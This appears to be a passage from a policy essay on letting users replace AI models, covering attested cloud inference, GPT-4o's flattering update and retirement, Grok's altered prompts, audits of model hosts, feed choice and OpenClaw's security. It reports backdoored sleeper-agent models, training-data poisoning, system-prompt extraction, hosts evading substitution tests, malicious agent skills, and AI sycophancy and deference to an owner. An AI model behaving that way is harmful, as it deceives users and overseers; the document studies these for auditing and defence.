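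2. **Published software.** Apple enters a cryptographic fingerprint of each software release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly rewrite. It publishes the software within 90 days, provides a virtual server for researchers to test on a Mac, and has offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.
3. **Remote attestation.** Before the phone sends anything, the server's security chip signs a statement of which software is running and which encryption key belongs to that server. The phone compares the software's fingerprint with the public log and sends nothing if they don't match.
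4. **Encrypted delivery.** The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

Google's version follows a similar plan, with its own AI chips and AMD processors that keep their memory encrypted.

Users still have to trust the company and its hardware. The phone checks the server, but the company that runs the server also wrote the phone's software and could change the check in an update. Apple publishes source code for only some components, so researchers must examine the rest as compiled code, which is slow. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected memory on Intel and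 AMD servers. The attack requires physical access, so for a large data centre the main danger is the operator or its staff. NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired to review its system, concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it.

Even so, this design would have prevented much of the harm in the three cases. A server that discards every request has no old chats for a court to preserve, which is why the order against OpenAI did not affect customers with zero data retention. A court could order the operator to start recording, but that would require new software, which phones would accept only after its fingerprint appeared in the public log. Echo owners' audio would have left the house, but Amazon could not have read it.

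Character.AI's service is harder to protect because its users want the characters to remember them. The chat history has to be stored, either on the user's device or on a server, encrypted so that only the user can read it. With such encryption, the winning bidder would have bought files it could not open. The company would also have been unable to scan old chats for signs that a child was in danger.

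Verifiable inference considerably weakens the privacy case for a local model. It gives people most of the same protection with a more capable model and no hardware to buy, and it protects those who never open the settings. It weakens the case for a right to substitute less, because the vendor decides whether to offer a verifiable service and can withdraw it, as Amazon withdrew its setting. Users with a right to substitute could choose another provider's private server. For example, Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, launched a chatbot called Confer in December 2025 that runs open-weight models on attested servers and encrypts chat histories with keys that stay with the user. A right that covered only models on the user's own hardware would exclude services like this, which may be the best private option for people with an ordinary laptop.

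## When a vendor changes or withdraws a model: GPT-4o and Grok

A vendor can change or withdraw a model even if it cannot read users' conversations with it. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot Grok several times in 2025, which altered its political answers. Users could see that something had changed but usually had to guess what. According to the auditability argument for local models, people who hold a model's weights can find out, because nobody else can alter their copy and they can test it as often as they like.

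### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. On the night of 27 April the company rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its tests missed the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it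 anyway.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it and included little about it in the release notes. Outsiders looked for the cause in the system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked GPT-4o into revealing its prompt, then compared it with the one in use after the reversal. But some of the differences may have been OpenAI's emergency fix, and OpenAI attributed the flattery mainly to training, which can't be seen in a prompt.

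### Withdrawal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the removal within 24 hours after paying customers protested, but only for subscribers (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*). Selecting a model still did not guarantee getting it, because ChatGPT could switch to another in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this in late September.

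On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models had become warmer and better at creative work, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because most users could not select the model. Even 0.1 percent could be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

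OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. But on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that was updated to match ChatGPT's. As of August 2026, the newest dated version available was from November 2024, so people who turned to the API to keep the model they knew got an older one. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model themselves. Their versions can imitate GPT-4o's tone, but they can't run the original model because only OpenAI has its weights.

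### What the Keep4o movement asked for

Opponents of the removal posted on social media under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found that many had built their work around GPT-4o, learning its quirks and refining their prompts to suit it. Some said its sudden removal hurt their business.

Wu's August 2026 study covers 61,846 original posts with the hashtag, written on X between August 2025 and March 2026 by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and some gave two. The most common reasons were trust or a continuing relationship with the model (37 percent), the way it answered (31 percent), users' rights (29 percent) and the lack of an equivalent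 replacement (28 percent).

Another count covers the 27,560 posts in which users made a specific demand. In 46 percent of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them; in 42 percent, they wanted continued access; and in 20 percent, they wanted more control over which model they used. Only 976 posts, or 3.5 percent, included requests for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes open weights and local models. Even GPT-4o's most committed users mostly wanted better treatment from the vendor, and few asked for anything like a right to substitute.

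These percentages are rough. The posts come from campaigners, who wrote an average of ten each. Wu has checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, using one human coder who agreed moderately to substantially with a panel of five models. Wu has not yet checked the sorting of demands in the same way.

### Grok's hidden instructions

In February 2025 users discovered that xAI's instructions were preventing Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company soon reversed the change and blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. By 13 April Grok had stopped naming the two men anyway and said the biggest source of misinformation was hard to identify (The Decoder, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*, 2025).

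On 14 May someone changed Grok's system prompt to require a particular answer on a political topic, and Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

Publishing Grok's prompts did not prevent the next incident. A new prompt on 7 July instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Programmer Lucas Hansen, quoted in Fortune (2025), linked this prompt to a rightward shift in Grok's answers. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). The company later blamed a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues,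 2025).

Access to Grok's old prompts let outsiders measure their effects. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface and repeated them with the prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData (2025)). A business version without the added prompt gave more neutral answers, which means that much of the steering came from the harness, as it does with sponsored advice.

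Some behaviour does not come from an explicit instruction. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts on the subject first. xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should agree with Musk or the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). People found this behaviour by asking the model questions, and would not have found it by reading the prompt.

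### What an outsider and an owner can check

| What an auditor needs | Through a vendor's interface | With the weights on the auditor's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | Only if the vendor offers a dated version and keeps it running | The file stays the same until its owner replaces it |
| The full instructions | Whatever the vendor publishes or someone extracts | All of them, if the harness is open too |
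| Repeatable runs | The same question can produce different answers, even at the most predictable setting | The same answer each time, with the same software, hardware and settings |
| Internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) | No access | The auditor can record them and change them |

A hosted model's output varies partly because the mix of requests a server handles together affects how it rounds its calculations, and because successive requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and found that its next-token probabilities kept fluctuating. Running one request at a time on one machine can avoid this.

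Repeatable runs make it easier to test for bias by changing one fact in a question, such as a company's name. On a local model with fixed settings, any difference in the answer must come from the new name, although an auditor still needs many questions to show a general bias.

A model's activations can reveal causes that don't appear in its answers. For example, a researcher could check whether a question about immigration activates the same internal pattern as Musk's name, even if the answer never mentions him. This takes skill, and the patterns are often hard to interpret.

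### Does a service run the model it names?

Many people who choose an open-weight model will rent it from a hosting company because their own computer is too small. They then have to trust that the company runs the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers to each, and counts how many characters match at the same position in each pair of answers. The distance between the two sources is:

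distance = average match within the service's answers + average match within the copy's answers − 2 × average match between the two

If both sources run the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The auditor flags the service if the distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce between two samples from the same model.

In the summer of 2024, tests of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one was about as far from the real Llama as a different model would be. A failure does not prove that the host swapped in another model, because it may have compressed Llama or changed its settings. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this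 conflict of interest.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest host could evade such tests, but does not estimate how many do. Programs that classify text by its style could not distinguish a model from a compressed copy better than chance. The test from Gao and colleagues failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy. Asking the model its name is even less useful, because the host can use a system prompt to make it give a false one.

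Later studies made monitoring cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months and watched for lasting shifts in the probabilities of the first token in the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs 14 cents a year per service, but it only works for services that reveal token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model can change which one it usually produces.

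| Study | What it tested | Share it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 services with Llama models, summer 2024 | 11 (35 percent) differed from Meta's weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 189 services, watched for more than four months | 29 (15 percent) probably changed at least once |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 24 services from three unofficial resellers | 11 (46 percent) looked like a different model |

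Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the highest share in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the vendor does not sell them. Their test matches answers to a database of known models. In a controlled trial, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of genuine cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the one advertised. A cheating reseller would have little reason to supply such a model, so some mismatches may reflect careless routing or errors in the test.

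Tests for detecting when resellers substitute one model for another are improving. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and caught all 155 substitutions in its trial, with no false alarms on 16 honest controls. It needs the vendor's official service for comparison, so it cannot show whether the vendor itself has changed the model. Open weights provide an independent reference. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that an auditor can use them to calculate how likely the real model was to write each word of an answer. It also warns against comparing a service with only one setup, because honest hosts choose different settings and default prompts, usually without documenting them.

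An open-weight model can still change when people rent it from a host. Of the 37 changes in the four-month study, 34 affected open-weight models, while the study found none in OpenAI's 19 services. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give the researchers details. The auditability argument is therefore much stronger for models people run themselves than for models they rent.

### The case against relying on audits

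Few users can audit a model by comparing probabilities or recording activations, and a fixed file does not help those who cannot test it. Specialists can audit models for them, as the New York Times did with Grok. One careful study of a popular open-weight model applies to every identical copy, but it applies less well to copies that people have retrained or given different instructions. Users therefore benefit less from shared audits as they customise their assistants more.

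Weights can also carry hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on examples that provoked it could teach the model to hide it better. A user who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. An honest developer could also release a model with hidden behaviour. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

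Hidden triggers are a serious objection to the claim that open weights are transparent, but they are a weaker reason to prefer a vendor's model, which could contain them too. Chauvin and colleagues mention that insiders, bad updates or compromised suppliers could introduce them. Access to the weights also makes some defences possible. Anthropic later found that it could use a simple test on activations to detect almost perfectly when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave, although triggers that arise in other ways may be harder to detect. A vendor can run such tests on its own model and, unlike a single user, can also watch for suspicious behaviour across millions of conversations.

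The last objection is that a frozen model keeps its faults. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone within days. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute points out that if it had been an open-weight model, nobody could have recalled the copies. Users could have gone back to an earlier version, but those who enjoyed the flattery would have had little reason to. The traits some users most wanted to keep may have been the most harmful to them. OpenAI considered some users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o unhealthy and counted reducing it among GPT-5's improvements. By November 2025, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

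However, vendors' control over their models does not ensure that they fix faults quickly. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16 percent of requests to one model, according to the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues. Outside monitoring could help vendors as well as users.

### Remedies short of substitution

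The easiest remedy is for vendors to give notice of changes. After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models. Three months later it removed GPT-4o without warning, which suggests that a voluntary promise is not enough. The two weeks' notice in 2026 gave people time to save their work and try other models, but that is short for someone who has built a business around GPT-4o. A rule could require longer notice for planned retirements and still let vendors make urgent safety fixes at once, provided they explain them afterwards.

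**Pinned versions** would address more of the Keep4o complaints. Developers can already request a dated version of many models, and the lack of detected changes in OpenAI's services is some evidence that these versions stay fixed. Individual ChatGPT users have no such option, though organisations can keep some older models for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Extending this to individual subscribers would use some of OpenAI's computing capacity but require no new technology. Users would still lose a pinned version when the vendor retired it, and they could pin only the versions the vendor offered. OpenAI never offered a dated version of the GPT-4o that its users knew in late 2025.

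Published prompts would have made the Grok incidents of February and May easier to identify. They do not show what a model learned in training, and readers cannot tell whether the published prompt is the one in use. Remote attestation, which Apple and Google use for private requests, could prove that it is. Cai and colleagues tested secure hardware with a small Llama model and found that it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3 percent. The main obstacle is that vendors have to agree to use attestation.

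**Releasing the weights of retired models** comes closest to what a local model offers. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2, which it had introduced a year earlier. The download is about 500 GB, and xAI instructs users to run it on eight graphics processors with more than 40 GB of memory each. Researchers and hosting companies can use it, but hardly anyone can run it at home. If OpenAI released the weights of GPT-4o, most of its former users probably could not run it at home either. They would have to rent it from a hosting company and would again need a way to check what the company was running.

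Releasing the weights is also irreversible, and it gives the model to people who want to remove its safeguards. A less drastic option is for the vendor to keep the weights and let approved researchers study them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This gives users no access, but the company could restore a model later. Long notice and extended access to a pinned version would help ordinary users more than a 500 GB file of weights. Regulators could require both without giving anyone a right to substitute.

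## Whether choice brings variety: social-media feeds and language models

Long notice and pinned versions help people keep a model they already like, while the pluralism argument for a right to substitute is about society as a whole. If a few vendors' models summarise the news, draft people's messages and recommend what they buy, one company's leanings, or a hidden instruction like those that shifted Grok's political answers, can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. Letting people replace those models should divide that influence among more parties.

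User-controlled models can act as a check on vendor-controlled assistants only if people switch to them, the models behave differently, and the difference does some good. If one user in ten switches and the new model gives a materially different answer one time in five, only 2 percent of all answers change, and some of those may be worse. Hardly anyone can yet replace the model inside a mainstream assistant, so the evidence on switching comes from browsers, search engines and social media.

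### Browser choice screens

Since March 2024 the Digital Markets Act has required Apple and Google to show phone users in the EU a list of browsers and ask them to pick one. Switching takes a few taps, so these choice screens are an easy test of whether people will leave a default when asked to choose.

Two studies of the law's effect seem to conflict. *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) compared EU countries with other rich countries, using page views from more than 1.5 million websites. In its estimates, the law lowered Chrome's share by 1.8 percentage points and Google's share of searches, which had been above 95 percent, by about 0.6 points. Firefox and Opera gained the most among rival browsers, but less than half a point each. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) counted Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU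 countries and 43 others. From 15 months after the rules took effect, Firefox had 113 percent more daily users on Apple's mobile devices than it would otherwise have had, and 12 percent more on Android.

Both can be right, because few people used Firefox on phones to begin with. The gain across both systems was 26 percent, or roughly a million extra daily users in a union of about 450 million people. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people have picked Firefox on these screens more than six million times. Many of them evidently would have used it anyway or don't open it every day. Mozilla attributes the Firefox study to independent researchers, although the company supplied the data and employs two of the seven authors.

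Later figures show no surge in Firefox use. According to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), Firefox's share of mobile traffic worldwide rose from 0.58 to 0.66 percent in a year. In Germany, one of its strongest markets, its share across all devices fell from 12.2 to 11.8 percent between the summers of 2025 and 2026. Most Firefox use is on desktop computers, where the choice screens have mostly not appeared. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) says that alternative browsers "reported a surge in use". *Assessing and Improving DMA Impact* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, had warned two months earlier that the available reports and studies were a poor basis for judging the law's effects.

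Design explains much of the gap between the two phone systems. Apple showed the choice screen to existing users, later removed the "Not Now" button, and now puts the chosen browser, if newly downloaded, in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Android showed the choice screen mainly on new phones and usually left Chrome in that spot. Akesson and colleagues estimate the effect of Android's screen on people who saw it. In a survey, 36 percent of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If the screen reached only those people, a 12 percent gain overall means a gain of about 33 percent among them. If Samsung phones, about half of the total, never showed it, the figure rises to 68 percent.

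Changing the default has moved more people than asking them to choose, as Vasquez Duque's comparison of earlier cases shows.

| Case | What regulators required | Estimated change in the leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Windows in the EU, 2010 | A browser choice screen | Internet Explorer down 2.1 points |
| Android in the EU, 2020 | A choice screen for search | Google down less than 1 point |
| DMA, 2024 | Choice screens for browsers and search | Chrome down 1.8 points, Google search down 0.6 |
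| Russia | An end to exclusive deals, plus a choice screen | Google down more than 10 points |
| Turkey | An end to exclusive deals, with no choice screen | Google down more than 10 points |

In Turkey, Huawei made the Russian search engine Yandex the default on its phones, and most owners presumably kept it. The Russian result is also partly due to Yandex's status as a national champion. For AI assistants, this suggests that a phone maker or employer that ships a different model could do more to spread influence than millions of users with a right they must exercise themselves. The DMA also provides for choice screens for virtual assistants, but the Commission's April 2026 list of 23 designated services included no assistants.

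Having many options also doesn't guarantee variety. Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU* lists 12 browsers for iPhones in Austria, but all of them still display web pages with Apple's engine.

### Custom feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, offers a closer parallel to replacing a model, because users can change the algorithm that ranks their posts almost freely. Since 2023, anyone has been able to write a program that selects and ranks posts for other users. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that when a user opens one of these *custom feeds*, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to an outside server, which returns a ranked list of posts. Users can also replace the company's own Discover feed with another, according to Bluesky's *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023).

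People have made many Bluesky feeds, but most attract almost nobody. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators in January 2026. Bluesky does not reveal who subscribes to a feed, so they counted likes. Only 49,069 feeds had any likes, and the median among those was three. 121 had more than 1,000.

The feeds had about 1.3 million likes in total, on a network where the researchers found 33 million accounts. Even if every like came from a different person, only about 4 percent of accounts had liked a feed. The true share is probably nearer 2 percent, because *Bluesky* (2024), an earlier count, found that people who liked any feeds liked about two on average. Actual use could be much higher, because some people use a feed without liking it.

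Low averages understate what a feed can be worth to the people who use it. One feed shows art only from accounts with few followers, to help newcomers, and another lets any reader add a post by replying with a keyword. A big platform has little reason to build either. But feed creators work mostly unpaid, and Bluesky doesn't share interaction data that would help them improve their rankings. Concentration has also reappeared in hosting, where a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85 percent of all custom feeds in 2024. Most feeds do little more than match keywords. Personal assistants could become similarly concentrated, with thousands of harnesses built on three or four open-weight models.

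### How similar the models are

How much variety switching models can bring depends on how much the models differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this on requests that have no single right answer. They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with a chatbot, chose 100, and had each model answer each of those 50 times. The study covers more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail.

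To compare two answers, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. For two lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

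These scores are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to *different* requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. The current version of their paper calls this a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.75 between two models may show little more than that both answered the same request. Some sameness remains, though, since 61 percent of pairs in one of the original tests scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas.

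Counting the ideas in the answers is more useful to a user. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. The share was 90.2 percent in the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open-weight models. The prompt wording and the age of the models differed, so these figures do not show that open-weight models are less original. But someone who switched from a vendor's assistant to a local model for a fresher metaphor would most likely still get a river.

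Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics in the newer study, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tried telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, which more than tripled one measure of how widely the answers spread. Among answers that a labelling model could sort by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35. The number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and more of the answers could not be sorted. Still, a user can make this change by adding one sentence to the harness, without replacing the model.

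### Political leaning and Chinese models

Political opinions show a similar pattern, though there is more room to change them deliberately. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 open and closed chat models, and most came out left of centre. Switching vendors would therefore have changed the tilt less than many users might expect. Such questionnaires are a rough guide, because *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's apparent views can change when it answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list.

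Rozado also shifted a model's political position by training it further on a modest amount of partisan text. Anyone with the weights can do this, so open-weight models may offer more political variety than their original releases did. It is a separate question whether left-wing and right-wing editions of the same model improve public debate.

The differences are sharpest on topics sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's app filtered answers about them. Running the downloaded model avoids that filter, but not the refusals and official phrases the model learned in training. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The US government has a stake in that finding,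 but users had noticed the same behaviour months earlier.

Switching models here replaces one set of influences with another, which a user who mostly asks about recipes and appointments may not notice. But open weights allow others to correct the model, which is not possible through DeepSeek's hosted service. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on these subjects.

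### Middleware and the experiment on X

The argument that variety does good predates chatbots. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed that social-media platforms let users hand the ranking and filtering of their feeds to outside services, which they called *middleware*. The platform would still supply the posts. One user might choose a civil rights group's ranking, another a fact-checking service or a family-friendly filter. Fukuyama's group mainly wanted to take power over public debate away from a few companies. Governments would also find it harder to suppress speech by pressuring one platform.

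Critics asked who would pay for these services and how they could work without exposing the data of a user's friends. Bluesky has avoided part of the privacy problem because its posts are public, but it has not solved the funding problem.

An experiment on X shows that a different ranking can change how people feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran it without the platform's help and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent them to the researchers' server. There, a language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. A post that expressed at least four of these attitudes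 counted as polarising.

After three days without changes, the extension altered some feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved polarising posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, who saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. In the other experiment, with 529 people, it added such posts to the treatment group's feeds.

| Change to the feed | Feeling towards the other party afterwards, on a 100-point scale | 95 percent confidence interval |
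|---|---|---|
| Fewer polarising posts | 2.1 points warmer | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More polarising posts | 2.5 points colder | 0.2 to 4.8 |

The researchers equate these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes a small change sound large, and the intervals only just exclude zero. The researchers did not report whether the effect outlasted the study. People with fewer polarising posts in their feeds reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

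The result offers evidence both for and against the pluralism argument. Outsiders can replace a dominant ranking and do some good, but a service that promoted hostility would do about as much harm. The participants also didn't choose their ranking, and 74 percent noticed no effect on their experience. The extension worked only on X's website, and it could demote posts but not search all of X's posts for better ones. To do the same in a phone app, a user's own assistant would need the kind of access that the Android order covers.

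### Models that agree with their users

People who can choose their model may pick one that tells them they are right. OpenAI's test users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, and that participants trusted the flattering replies more and rated them higher. A market that lets people switch models could therefore make answers vary more from person to person while exposing each person to less disagreement.

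Fukuyama's group had already answered this objection about filter bubbles. They argued that middleware should break up concentrated power, and that neither platforms nor governments should try to change citizens' political views. This is convincing as a defence against manipulation by one owner, since many biased filters are harder to capture than one, but it does little to address worries about polarisation.

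A better reply is that vendors are also tempted to favor flattery, as OpenAI's flattering update showed, because companies that rely on subscriptions or advertising want people to come back. Users may also choose more wisely when they write a standing instruction than when they react to a single answer. For example, someone can tell a local model once to look for flaws in every business plan, and no later update will soften its criticism.

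The X experiment gives this some support. Removing most of the hostility had no statistically significant effect on how long people stayed or how often they liked and shared posts, so a calmer ranking would not necessarily lose its audience. No one has yet tested what people would pick if they could choose among calm, angry and flattering options.

### Personalisation that users govern

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, propose giving users control over the information behind their recommendations. They point out that Amazon records what a person buys and YouTube records what the person watches, but only the user can combine the two and add that a baby is due in March. European law already gives people the right to download much of this data, and a language model can read the disorganized files that result, which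 few people could use before.

The test had 15 participants. An agent had to pick out the products a person would buy in the next three months from a list that also contained 40 decoys. With a year of the person's Amazon data, its top five picks included at least one real purchase in 86.6 percent of 351 trials. Adding the person's Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 90 percent. The improvement is statistically significant but modest, and it was measured against the same agent using less data, not against Amazon's own recommendation system.

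The participants controlled the data and the instructions, but not the model. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, and software removed or disguised sensitive details before Claude received the data. A local model could replace Claude and make this step unnecessary, if it can handle that much data.

Predicting purchases more accurately does not broaden people's interests, and could narrow them. But in a second task in the same study, the agent had to find each participant ten videos that matched their viewing habits and ten on interests they might have but had never shown on YouTube. On a platform, the company decides how much unfamiliar material to include. People who run their own agent can set that proportion themselves and change it when they get bored.

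## OpenClaw and the security of assistants that users run themselves

People who run their own agent also have to keep it secure. OpenClaw, a free open-source assistant, has been a large-scale test of how well that works. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and by early March 2026 some 247,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. Its security was poor in the first months but has improved a good deal since. Most of the problems came from the harness and its add-ons, but the choice of model also matters, and few people can run the models that best resist attack at home.

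### What runs on the user's machine

OpenClaw is a harness whose main program, the gateway, runs continuously on a laptop, a spare computer or a rented server. Its owner writes to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the assistant can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use the network and, if the owner connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. The computer's disk also stores login details for the connected accounts and transcripts of past sessions.

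This is enough to move the dentist appointment and tell the sister. The owner of a personal computer can give a program broad access without the kind of certificate that Google may require on Android.

The owner also chooses the model, and many people connect OpenClaw to a vendor's cloud model such as Claude or GPT. They still control the harness, but the vendor controls the model. Running the assistant at home does not guarantee privacy in this case, because the vendor receives whatever the harness sends to the model, which may include the sister's messages.

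OpenClaw's design assumes a single trusted owner. Anyone else allowed to message the assistant can use all of its powers. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval, a choice justified in the documentation as a deliberate convenience. The sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a command can reach, is optional. In January 2026, one of the project's maintainers warned that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for people who cannot use a command line.

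### Skills written by strangers

Owners extend OpenClaw with *skills*, which are folders that contain instructions in ordinary language and sometimes scripts. When the assistant loads a skill, OpenClaw adds the instructions to the text it sends the model. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found in March that a loaded skill had the same privileges as the owner. OpenClaw also installed skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry, without checking a digital signature, so it could not tell whether someone had tampered with them.

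Criminals soon took advantage of this. In early February the company Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the registry grew from 33,399 listings in March to 65,175 in June. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a new batch, including two that stole data from Macs.

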